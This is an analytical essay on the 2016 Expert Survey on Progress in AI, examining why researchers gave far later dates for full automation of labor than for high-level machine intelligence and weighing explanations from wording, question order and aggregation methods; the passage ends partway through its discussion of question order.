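# Framing effects on timeline answers in the 2016 AI expert survey

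## The survey's questions and how its dates were calculated

In May and June 2016, five researchers surveyed people who publish on machine learning about the future of artificial intelligence. Their 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI became a standard source for the claim that experts expect human-level AI by a given year. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, and the organisers repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions.

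*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) gave two very different dates for what looks like a single event. It reported a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task within 45 years, by 2061. For machines outperforming human workers in every occupation, the 50% date was 122 years away, in 2138. The 77-year gap is puzzling because an occupation seems to be made of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also outperform them in every occupation. Answers also came out later when respondents gave a probability for a set year than when they gave a year for a set probability.

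Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). To keep the survey to about twelve minutes, the team gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. Most got the question about tasks, and a smaller group got the one about occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 259 and 97 responses respectively, counted before data cleaning. The inconsistent answers of 45 and 122 years therefore come from two different groups, neither of which saw the other's question when answering.

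### What each group read

The task question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. The survey's definition is that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question concerned "full automation of labor", which later papers shorten to FAOL. An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor arrives when that holds for all of them: "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task". (The word "task" turns up in the second definition too, where it means the whole job.)

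AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* preserves the wording respondents saw on their screens. For both definitions, respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". So a machine that could do the work counts, even if nobody buys it, licenses it or wants to be served by it. The two blocks otherwise differed considerably.

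| | Task question (HLMI) | Occupation question (full automation of labor) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the survey | Page 1 of 7 | Page 1 of 7 |
| Forecasts requested beforehand | None | Truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, then an occupation the respondent expects to be among the last |
| "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Yes | Yes, with a reminder at the "last occupation" question |
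| Jury-member clause | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption | Yes | No |
| Wording of the event | HLMI "existing" | Full automation of labor, which "will happen" in one of the two formats |
| Years named, where the question named years | 10, 20 and 40 | 10, 20 and 50 |

Each forecast in the row on earlier forecasts took three numbers. Someone in the occupation group had therefore typed fifteen numbers, and named a job that machines would be slow to take over, before seeing the words "full automation of labor". Someone in the task group read a definition of HLMI a few lines long and answered at once. The occupation group saw that definition only on the second page, where it introduced questions about what would follow HLMI.

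The feasibility instruction cannot be the difference between the two blocks, since the occupation group received it twice, though respondents may not have followed it. A random subset of each group also got an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the question, and another subset got a box for the considerations behind their answers.

The 40 in the last row was a mistake. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a results page more detailed than the paper, describes it as a typo for 50. The published paper lists the years as 10, 25 and 50, which matches neither block in the printout.

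The team also estimated dates a third way. They asked some respondents how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the way to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If a subfield had covered a quarter of the distance in ten years, it would need thirty more at the same pace. The team intended the three methods to average out unknown framing biases.

### Two ways of asking for a forecast

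Someone might think that HLMI may come soon, will more likely come in the middle of the century, and could take far longer. The standard way to express such a forecast is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The curve never falls, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

Respondents could not enter a whole probability curve in a web form, so Grace and colleagues asked for three points on it. They used two question formats, each given to half the respondents. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents were shown 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the number of years until each probability was reached. In the fixed-years format, they were shown the years and filled in the probabilities.

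A hypothetical respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 25% within 20, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. In the fixed-probabilities format, which uses 10%, 50% and 90%, this person would answer 10, 40 and 100 years. In the fixed-years format, which uses 10, 20 and 40 years, the same person would answer 10%, 25% and 50%. These different-looking answers are all points on one curve, and two of the points (10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years) appear in both sets.

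Grace and colleagues therefore call the two formats logically equivalent, except that they sample different parts of the curve. The fixed-probabilities format always obtains a point near the top, at 90%. The fixed-years format for HLMI stops at year 40, so it records nothing above 50% for this respondent.

### From three answers to a headline date

The figures of 45 and 122 years are results of a calculation described in the paper's statistical appendix, not answers that any respondent typed.

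The calculation begins with one respondent's three answers, each treated as a point that pairs a number of years with a probability. The team fitted a gamma distribution to these points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for waiting times with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, in which the probability density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). The cumulative curve starts at zero today, rises, and levels off towards 100%. The team chose k and θ by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three points. A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points exactly, so it may lie somewhat above or below the respondent's answers.

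The fit gives every respondent a complete curve, including for years and probabilities the survey didn't ask them about. It also makes the two formats comparable. Half of the sample gave years and the other half gave percentages, which can't sensibly be averaged together, but the curves fitted to them can be.

The averaging goes year by year. For each future year t the team took the mean of all the respondents' probabilities:

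F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

Here F₁ is the first respondent's fitted curve, F₂ is the second's, and N is the number of respondents. F(t) is the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year it reaches 50%. For HLMI, the aggregate draws on both formats and reaches 10% at 9 years and 50% at 45 years. For full automation of labor, it reaches 10% at 20 years and 50% at 122 years.

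A raw median is the middle answer to one question, using the answers as respondents typed them. AI Impacts reported that among people who answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format, the raw median for a 50% chance was 40 years. The term is easy to confuse because the paper's figures use "median" for the year at which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%, which need not be the middle respondent's year.

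An example with two invented respondents shows how the survey's headline date can differ from the median answer. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66. Ben's answers are 15, 100 and 332 years. These answers fit gamma curves with k = 1, on which the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every 20 years for Ana and every 100 years for Ben. The median of their 50% answers is 60 years, midway between 20 and 100. The headline date instead comes from averaging the two curves. At year 40, Ana's curve is at 75% and Ben's is at 24%, so the average is just under 50%. It reaches 50% a few months later, which gives a headline date of 41 years, to the nearest year.

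Suppose next that Ben keeps his 50% date of 100 years but becomes very sure of it, and answers 92, 100 and 108. By year 80 Ana's curve has reached 94%, which adds 47 points to the average, but Ben's is still close to zero, so the average doesn't cross 50% until about year 90. The headline date has more than doubled, even though neither person has changed their 50% answer and the median of the pair is still 60.

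The aggregate date therefore depends on how spread out each person's forecast is as well as on where its middle lies. This is a legitimate way to combine opinions, and it uses information that a raw median ignores. But "researchers expect HLMI in 45 years" is shorthand for a date read from an averaged curve, and two groups can differ on that number because of differences in their middle answers, their uncertainty, or both.

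### Framing effects and random assignment

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format when the question asked is logically the same. Looking for such effects was part of the survey's design. Describing the later rounds, Grace and colleagues explain that they gave variants of a question to different random subsets of respondents to measure framing effects and reduce their influence on the results. They cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing.

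Assigning the questions at random matters because AI researchers disagree so much. In the 2016 data, the aggregate HLMI forecast was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. If respondents had chosen their own question, and North Americans had tended to choose the one about jobs, that question would have produced later dates even if its wording had no effect. Random assignment spreads region, seniority, temperament and everything else that shapes a forecast across both groups in the same proportions, apart from chance, so the only systematic difference between the groups is the question. AI Impacts describes the smaller pool answering each question as "an unbiased sample of the larger population".

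Chance could have affected the answers of a group of 97, but an uneven mix of regions is very unlikely to have produced the gap between 45 and 122 years. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave the earliest regional date for full automation of labor, 104 years, which is still thirty years later than the North Americans' date for HLMI.

Random assignment establishes only the causal part of the definition of a framing effect, and only for the whole block of questions. The occupation group read a different definition from the task group, had already typed fifteen numbers, and was not told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Comparing the two groups cannot separate the effects of these differences. Statistics also cannot settle whether the questions were "logically the same", which is a matter of argument. The two formats are close to logically the same by construction, but Grace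 and colleagues described the task and occupation questions more cautiously, as "logically similar".

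## The gap between automating all tasks and automating all occupations

Respondents gave later answers to the occupation question than to the task question on every measure the organisers published. The aggregate forecasts below combine both question formats, while each raw median comes from a single format.

| Measure | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (full automation of labor) |
|---|---|---|
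| Aggregate forecast, 10% chance | 9 years | 20 years |
| Aggregate forecast, 50% chance | 45 years | 122 years |
| Raw median, 10% chance | 15 years | 50 years |
| Raw median, 50% chance | 40 years | 90 years |
| Raw median, 90% chance | 100 years | 200 years |
| Raw median, chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Raw median, chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Raw median, longest period named | 30% within 40 years | 3% within 50 years |

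The 50% dates are 50 years apart on the raw medians, compared with 77 in the aggregates. The two gaps needn't match, because the aggregates mix both formats and depend on how the team fitted and averaged the curves. But even in the answers respondents typed, the median respondent in the occupation group thought full automation of labor would take 50 years to become 10% likely, while the median respondent in the task group thought HLMI would be 50% likely within 40 years.

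The largest difference is in the median chance within 20 years, which was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation of labor. AI Impacts correctly called this a factor of a thousand, but it depends on very few answers. The occupation question had 97 responses, about half of them in the fixed-years format, so one or two people in the middle of roughly fifty determined the 0.01% median. If they had answered 1%, the factor would be ten.

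The last row is stronger evidence, even though a typo gave the task group 40 years instead of 50. An event can't be more likely to happen within 40 years than within 50, so if the occupation group had also been asked about 40 years, coherent respondents would have answered 3% or less, compared with the task group's 30%.

### Two discrepancies in the published figures

Some accounts put the gap at 75 years instead of 77. The difference comes from the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which gives the 2016 date for full automation of labor as 2138 in an appendix table and 2136 in the running text. Reprocessing of the old data might explain the 2136 date, though a reprocessed date ought to appear in the table as well. Grace and colleagues did change their code and data cleaning between editions, and they mention in the preprint that this moved the 2022 date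 for HLMI from 2059 to 2060.

Rounding is a likelier explanation. The abstract of Grace et al. (2017), which first reported the 2016 results, rounded 122 years to 120, and the journal abstract kept the rounded number. Adding 120 to 2016 gives 2136. The unrounded figures give a gap of 77 years.

The other discrepancy is in a raw median for full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues list 50, 100 and 200 years in the 2018 paper's appendix, but AI Impacts' results page lists 50, 90 and 200. That page gives 50, 100 and 200 as the medians for a neighbouring item, which asked about the occupation each respondent had named as likely to be among the last automated. Someone may have copied the wrong row into the paper, or a difference in data cleaning could have produced the 100. With either number, the occupation group's median is more than twice the task group's 40 years.

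### Asia and North America

The regional results suggest that the gap did not come from just one part of the research community, such as people who learned the words "task" and "occupation" in a second language. The table gives the aggregate 50% dates.

| Region of undergraduate study | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 years | 104 years | 74 years |
| North America | 74 years | 169 years | 95 years |

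Region was the strongest predictor of HLMI dates that the team found, well ahead of seniority and citation count, but the choice of question mattered more. Respondents who had studied in North America gave HLMI dates 44 years later than those who had studied in Asia, and dates for full automation of labor about 64 years later. Respondents who had studied in Europe fell between these groups on full automation of labor, at 131 years. Asking about occupations (full automation of labor) instead of tasks (HLMI) added 74 years to the answer in the Asian group and 95 in the North American group.

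The occupation figures come from only 97 responses. If these were split between regions as the whole sample was, about 30 came from people who had studied in Asia and about 25 from people who had studied in North America. The exact sizes of the regional gaps are therefore unreliable, but both gaps are large and in the same direction.

### Why the answers look incoherent

Two forecasts can differ by 77 years without contradicting each other if they concern different events. The charge of incoherence rests on an argument that one of these events includes the other:

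1. Every occupation is a task or is made up of tasks.
2. Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. So once HLMI exists, machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which is full automation of labor.
4. So by any given date, full automation of labor is at least as probable as HLMI.

The last step is a basic rule of probability. If one event cannot have happened unless another has, the other must be at least as probable. A house can't be finished without a roof, so the chance that it has a roof by June is at least the chance that it is finished by June. In symbols, for every year t:

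P(full automation of labor by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

If every respondent had thought full automation of labor at least as likely as HLMI by every date, the averaged curves would have kept that order, and the aggregate probability of full automation would have reached 50% within 45 years. It took 122 years to reach 50%, so at least some respondents must have given full automation a lower probability than HLMI for some dates.

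AI Impacts drew this conclusion on its results page, saying that HLMI logically has to come after full automation of labor. Strictly, the two could also arrive together. AI Impacts also points out that respondents put HLMI ahead of the automation of even a single occupation, AI researcher. The raw median time to a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for AI researcher. This comparison needs a weaker premise, because it assumes only that AI research is made up of tasks, not that every occupation is.

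The survey team seems to have regarded tasks and occupations as two descriptions of the same thing. Their appendix lists the occupation question as one of three framings for eliciting HLMI predictions. They based their definition of HLMI on one from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required a machine to match a typical person in most professions. They also asked how soon machines would be vastly better than humans "at all professions" once HLMI existed, and their paper reported the answers as being about "all tasks".

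Grace and colleagues later became more cautious, calling the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable" in the 2024 preprint. In both versions, they wrote that HLMI seems either to imply that full automation of labor has arrived or to suggest that it is close.

### Testing the premises on hard cases

A standard working assumption in automation research is that an occupation is made up of tasks. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation, and researchers test AI systems on them. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and over 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025.

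Results like these concern individual tasks, but a job can seem to be more than a list of tasks. A school caretaker's tasks might include servicing the boiler, clearing snow and locking up. A machine could do all of these better than the caretaker and still be worse at the job, because the most valuable thing the caretaker does on a given morning may be to notice a damp patch on a ceiling and decide that it matters more than the snow.

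But the caretaker also notices the damp patch and sets priorities, and HLMI requires machines to be better at every task, including those missing from a database. Similarly, if machines do each part of a job for less, the whole job costs less unless fitting the parts together is expensive, and fitting them together is another task. The caretaker is a counterexample only if "task" is read narrowly as a bounded piece of work that someone could write down in advance. The survey's wording doesn't favour that reading, because its definition of full automation of labor calls a whole occupation "the task".

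It is coherent to expect one task to be automated long before the job it belongs to. The 2016 respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee within about 6 years, and to be able to replace a retail salesperson within about 15. These forecasts are compatible because sales staff do more than fold clothes. They would conflict only if respondents expected that the job still couldn't be automated once machines could do all of its tasks.

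Unpaid tasks make the gap harder to explain. "Every task" may include things people do for themselves, such as settling their own babies or looking for their own lost keys. In that case, HLMI requires more than full automation of labor and should come later. If "human workers" limits the definition to paid work, the two events roughly coincide, so neither reading explains why respondents expected HLMI first.

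Future jobs could help explain the gap if respondents counted them in "all occupations" but took "every task" to mean only today's tasks. New occupations might then keep appearing after machines can do everything people do now. However, neither definition limits tasks to today's, and a new occupation would bring new tasks with it.

In some jobs, being human is itself an advantage. The 2016 respondents expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres within about 12 years. Professional runners would presumably keep their jobs, because spectators want to watch people race. The jury-member clause in both definitions excludes that advantage, so the runner's job is only to cover the distance quickly, which a machine that does every task can do. The premise fails only for respondents who applied the clause to tasks but forgot it for occupations. For them, running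 or the priesthood might never become automatable.

The argument also takes for granted that both forecasts are made under the same assumptions, but only the task group was told to assume that science continues undisrupted. A person who expected a disruption could coherently give full automation of labor a lower probability than HLMI.

If the other premises hold, someone who accepts both groups' median answers from the last row of the first table would have to be at least 90% sure that a disruption will seriously set back science, which is a possible but extreme view. This person gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years if there is no disruption, and full automation of labor a 3% chance within 50 years whether or not there is one. The 3% must be at least 30% multiplied by the chance of no disruption, so the chance of no disruption is at most 10%.

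### What follows if a premise fails

If any of these exceptions is real, HLMI does not guarantee full automation of labor, and the two dates don't contradict each other. The gap is then a forecast of a long period in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet nobody could build a machine to do the whole job in at least one occupation. The exceptions would make such a period possible, but they don't explain why it would last most of a century, especially since designing better machines would be one of the tasks machines did better than people.

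Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents didn't have such a period in mind. Asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of it, and a 50% chance within thirty years. Being vastly better at all professions is a higher bar than full automation of labor. So when the question linked HLMI to professions, the typical respondent thought full automation of labor might well follow within thirty years. These medians don't strictly rule out a 77-year wait, since the remaining 50% of the probability could lie centuries away.

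Another way to explain the gap is to treat full automation of labor as an economic event, although this contradicts the question's instruction to consider feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Firms, regulators and customers take time to adopt what machines can already do, which would explain the gap. This misreading matters mainly because it suggests that respondents could have made it too.

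### Two groups or one person

No respondent contradicted themselves by giving these dates, because each person forecast only one of the two events.

Random assignment still allows a conclusion about individuals, because each group represents the whole sample. If every researcher would have given full automation of labor at least as high a probability as HLMI, the group averages would have followed the same order, apart from chance. Instead, the average for full automation of labor was much lower. If the premises hold, at least some researchers would therefore have given incompatible answers to the two questions, had they been asked either one.

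This is weaker than holding two contradictory beliefs at once. Someone who saw both questions side by side might notice the conflict and revise one answer. The 2016 design can't show which one they would revise, so it can't show which date is closer to what they believe.

The occupation group answered several related questions in a row, which allows a limited check for contradictions within one person's answers. Each respondent forecast when an occupation likely to be among the last automated would be automated, and then when all labor would be. Full automation of labor can't come before the automation of that occupation, because it includes it. But in AI Impacts' figures, the raw median time to a 50% chance was 100 years for the late occupation and 90 years for all occupations, which could not happen if everyone had answered both questions coherently. If the correct median for full automation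 of labor is instead the 100 years given in the published paper, the two medians are equal and are not evidence of a contradiction.

Respondents who had studied in Asia show a similar reversal. Their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher within 109 years and all occupations within 104 years, even though AI researcher is one of those occupations. The group had around thirty people, so a few skipped questions or badly fitting curves could account for the five-year difference.

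Individual respondents may be somewhat inconsistent, but only by 5 or 10 years. Those who had just thought about particular jobs gave roughly consistent dates for automating all jobs. The 77-year difference is between these respondents and those asked about tasks.

### The later surveys

The gap appeared again in both later editions of the survey. The dates below are when the aggregate forecast reaches 10% and 50% probability.

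| Survey | HLMI, 10% | Full automation, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Full automation, 50% | Gap at 50% | Responses (HLMI / full automation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 259 / 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 461 / 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714 / 774 |

AI Impacts wrote in its announcement of the 2023 results that the two questions had received very different answers "as always". The questions had 774 and 1,714 usable responses, so chance is no longer a serious explanation for the gap. The survey also expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, but that is not a serious explanation either, because researchers who had published at the two original conferences differed from the rest by only about six years on full automation of labor and about three months on HLMI.

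The gap was smaller in 2023 than in 2016 when measured in years, but larger when measured as a ratio. In the 2016 survey, the forecast time from the survey year to full automation of labor was 2.7 times the forecast time to HLMI. The ratio was 3.7 in the 2022 survey and 3.9 in the 2023 survey.

Answers to the two questions also changed differently over time. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor moved 26 years later. The small groups of respondents in those two years may explain part of this difference. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date moved 48 years earlier.

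A third method in the 2023 survey weakly suggests that the question about full automation of labor is the outlier. This method extrapolates from progress in each respondent's own subfield. It gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation of labor. The evidence is weak because, as Grace and colleagues point out, no particular share of subfields has to reach human level before machines can do everything.

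These repetitions show that the gap is reproducible, but they can't identify its cause because the organisers kept the questions, and the other differences between the two blocks, almost unchanged.

A 2019 survey falls between those of 2016 and 2022, but its timeline answers are hard to compare with the 2016 ones because it defined human-level machine intelligence more loosely. Baobao Zhang, one of the 2016 authors, ran it with other colleagues. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, a population close to that of 2016, and 524 took part. Machines could meet the 2019 definition by doing almost every task, while the 2016 definition requires every task. The few hardest tasks, which the looser definition doesn't require, can delay the date for "every task" by decades, just as the last few occupations can delay full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues leave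 the 2019 survey out of their comparison of the two dates and cite it instead for its question on whether the effects of advanced AI will be good or bad.

The organisers ran a fourth edition in 2024. In July 2025, Grace replied to a forum thread by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts described them as "coming soon" in its FAQ that October, and the notice was still there in June 2026. As of early December 2026, neither of the two dates appears to have been published. The latest available pair, 2047 and 2116, comes from answers researchers gave in October 2023.

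## Explanations from the wording and order of the questions

After three surveys, Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what accounts for the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. They and other commentators have suggested several causes, some involving how respondents understood the wording and others involving the five forecasts the occupation group made before the question about full automation of labor.

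One of those five forecasts, for the job of AI researcher, helps to test nearly every suggestion. It concerns a single occupation with little physical work, and respondents made it before reading the phrase "full automation of labor". They still gave AI researcher a later date than the task group gave HLMI, with a raw median of 50 years compared with 40. The fixed-years answers show the same pattern, with a median chance of 10% for AI researcher within 50 years, compared with 30% for HLMI within 40.

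The difference is larger in the aggregate forecasts, which put HLMI at 45 years and full automation of labor at 122. In *Do AI Experts Exist?* (2017), the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey read a forecast of about 88 years for AI researcher off one of the paper's graphs. On that reading, about 43 of the 77 years between HLMI and full automation fall between HLMI and AI researcher. The share is smaller in the raw medians, at 10 years out of 50. Either way, part of the gap was already present in the answers the occupation group gave before reaching the final question.

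### "Task" as something narrow

Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, an explanation that at least one former AI Impacts researcher favours. Translating a text or folding a shirt has a clear start and end and an obvious standard of success, unlike a school caretaker's unwritten duties, such as noticing a damp patch. Someone who read the question this way could expect machines to outperform people at every task by mid-century and still expect many jobs not to be automated by then. The survey's definitions don't favour that reading, but the explanation only requires that respondents adopted it.

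If they did, the date for "every task" should be close to the date for the hardest tasks that come to mind, and dates for demanding jobs should be later. The 2023 survey results fit this well. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave all but six of the survey's 39 example tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The two hardest were proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, at 22 years, and solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, at 27 years. HLMI came between them at 24 years, and full automation of labor was at 93 years.

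A respondent who interpreted "tasks" broadly should have put HLMI later than everything on the list, because "every task" includes the listed tasks and many others. The open mathematical problems may be an exception, since a problem that no person has solved may not count as something human workers do. The HLMI date allows almost no extra time for tasks harder than the examples.

If the 2016 survey ran in the order shown in AI Impacts' printout, the example tasks can't have taught respondents what a "task" was before they answered the HLMI questions. If respondents read the word narrowly, they already had that reading when they started the survey. The printout has HLMI on page 1 of 7 and the example tasks on page 5. It is missing some of the randomization logic, but Grace and colleagues also list the HLMI questions first and the example tasks sixth, and say that respondents got the questions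 in roughly that order.

The wording of the HLMI definition gave respondents some reason not to think of narrow tasks like folding a shirt. Its only example is being accepted as a jury member, which is an open-ended role. Respondents may have skimmed the definition, though.

Earlier surveys offer some evidence that asking about jobs is not enough to produce late dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined HLMI in terms of most professions, not every task. Yet AI Impacts reports that in the earlier surveys it knew of, the median date for a 50% chance of something like HLMI fell between 2035 and 2050, earlier than the 2016 survey's task question produced. The comparison is imperfect because "most" professions is a much lower bar than all of them, and the hardest few could account for a long delay.

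Another difference in wording would produce the opposite of the observed gap. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) may suggest one general system that can do anything, while full automation of labor requires only that someone could build a suitable machine for each occupation. Separate machines should be easier to build, so this reading puts HLMI later. The word "unaided" in the HLMI definition does not distinguish the two questions, because the full survey also required "unaided machines" for an occupation to count as automatable. McCluskey, who was comparing the definitions quoted in the paper, suggested that the word should make HLMI look farther off.

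### Physical work

Respondents might have thought of tasks as mental work but of occupations as including manual work. Grace and colleagues raised this possibility in the 2024 preprint, based on their experience testing the questions. AI Impacts says that in this testing, people took the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. The suggestion therefore has some basis in what people said, but the preprint doesn't report how many said it, and the 2025 journal version omits the suggestion.

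Respondents' forecasts for individual jobs were nearly the opposite of the pattern expected if physical work caused the gap. That pattern would have manual jobs automated last and desk jobs automated by about the time of HLMI. The raw medians for a 50% chance of automation were 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople and 30 for surgeons, all earlier than HLMI, and 50 for AI researchers.

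The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated suggest the same conclusion. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the job families of the O\*NET database.

| Job family | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

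Construction, repair and farming are missing from the top five. Laboratory scientists and nurses do some physical work, but the largest group of answers named jobs that people do at a computer.

Respondents also don't seem to have expected machines to take decades longer to master manual skills than everything else. In 2023 they gave even odds that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, seven years before their date for HLMI. Some individuals may have left physical work out of "every task", but this can explain only a small part of the gap.

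### Feasibility and adoption

Grace and colleagues also suggested that respondents thought full automation of labor required employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The phrase "full automation of labor" does sound like it describes an economy in which nobody works.

In a 2017 post, McCluskey described trying to believe this and giving up, because the two definitions seem to differ less in that way the longer one compares them. McCluskey also considered jobs that might survive because of status or law, such as the queen of England, waiters in expensive restaurants, and the attendants who pump petrol in New Jersey, although most American drivers have pumped their own for decades. McCluskey doubted that machine learning researchers had such cases in mind.

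The phrase itself can't explain much of the gap. Just before it appeared, the same respondents estimated when the occupation they expected to be among the last automated would be automated. That question used the words "fully automatable" and included a reminder to consider feasibility, but the median answer was 100 years, no earlier than the answer for full automation of labor. If adoption explains the gap, respondents must have been thinking of adoption throughout the block.

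Respondents' dates for the easier jobs make it unlikely that they were predicting adoption rather than feasibility. The median respondent gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automatable within 10 years and a 90% chance within 20. This was an optimistic but unremarkable forecast for 2016 of when the technology would work. If respondents had instead been predicting when haulage companies would have replaced their drivers, they would have left almost no time for regulators to approve the trucks and for firms to buy them. Respondents could have thought about feasibility for truck drivers and adoption for the last occupation, but it is hard to see why they would switch just as the survey repeated the instruction to think about feasibility.

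### The assumption that science continues undisrupted

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues suggest this difference as a possible cause of the gap in the later surveys, and the 2016 questions differed in the same way.

The assumption was probably left out of the occupation questions by accident. It had appeared in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which was the model for the HLMI question but not for the occupation questions.

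Taken literally, the clause can only make full automation of labor later, which matches the direction of the gap. But it would need a very large effect to explain the gap's size. By the previous section's calculation, someone who accepted both groups' median answers would have to be at least 90% sure that a disruption would seriously set back science within 50 years.

The occupation group's other answers suggest that they didn't think a major setback to science was almost certain. None of their questions included the clause, so all their forecasts should reflect any fear of disruption. But the median chance that surgeons would be automatable rose from 20% within 20 years to 50% within 50 years, and for retail salespeople it rose from 60% to 91.5%. People who were almost certain of a major setback in that period would have little reason to expect so much progress after the first 20 years.

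The clause telling people to assume that science continues smoothly might also make them picture smooth progress and therefore give an earlier date, even if they had never thought a disruption likely. This would be a framing effect in the ordinary sense. The published answers don't rule it out, but it would have to be very large to account for most of the gap.

### Reluctance and reassurance

Respondents may have understood both questions but been reluctant to accept what one of the answers implied. The economist Jakub Growiec has suggested that people predict a late date for full automation of labor because they resist the idea of an AI takeover. If machines do every job, they also do the jobs of chief executives, generals and ministers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a tool people control.

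This explanation works only if respondents noticed the implication in one question and missed it in the other, since "every task" includes every decision that a chief executive or minister makes. That is possible, because the word "occupation" brings particular office-holders to mind more readily than "task" does. But respondents also expected the job of AI researcher to be automated after HLMI, and AI researchers don't govern anyone. Only 49 of the answers in the table above named a management job.

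Researchers also didn't avoid the subject of AI takeover when Grace and colleagues raised it directly in 2023. One question asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 51% of those who answered it gave at least 10%. However, respondents also rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median below "even chance". Many researchers may well find a takeover implausible, but that doesn't explain why they would give different dates for two events that both imply one.

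McCluskey preferred a more cynical explanation, that researchers adjust their answers to what people want to hear. They might want funders to believe that AI will solve its big problems within a researcher's career, and voters to believe that it won't cause mass unemployment until today's workers have retired. They would then give an early date for HLMI and a late one for full automation of labor, especially since Grace and colleagues say the occupation question "emphasized consequences for employment". McCluskey still found the size of the effect strange.

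The other answers in the occupation block contradict the part about voters. Respondents trying to calm fears of unemployment would be unlikely to predict that machines will be able to replace truck drivers in 10 years and shop assistants in 13.5. The survey results also count against the part about careers. Senior researchers have fewer working years left, so if respondents chose dates within their own careers, senior researchers would give earlier dates than junior ones, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict HLMI dates. The survey was also confidential, so respondents had little reason to choose answers that would impress others.

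### What the list of occupations does to the answer

The remaining explanations concern question order. The table lists the occupation group's raw medians in the order respondents saw the questions. Each column comes from a different half of the group.

| Question, in order | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
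| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |
| Occupation named by the respondent as among the last | 100 | 3.5% |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 3% |

The last two rows are nearly the same. In the fixed-probabilities format, both have medians of 50 years for a 10% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Respondents seem to have decided when the hardest job they could think of would be automated and then given roughly that answer for all jobs. The reversal in the two 50% dates is the small incoherence described in the previous section, which disappears if the published paper's figure of 100 years is correct.

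Respondents in the task group were not asked to think of the hardest job to automate. Psychologists have described several ways that thinking of one could affect a respondent's answer, and not all of them would lead to a later date.

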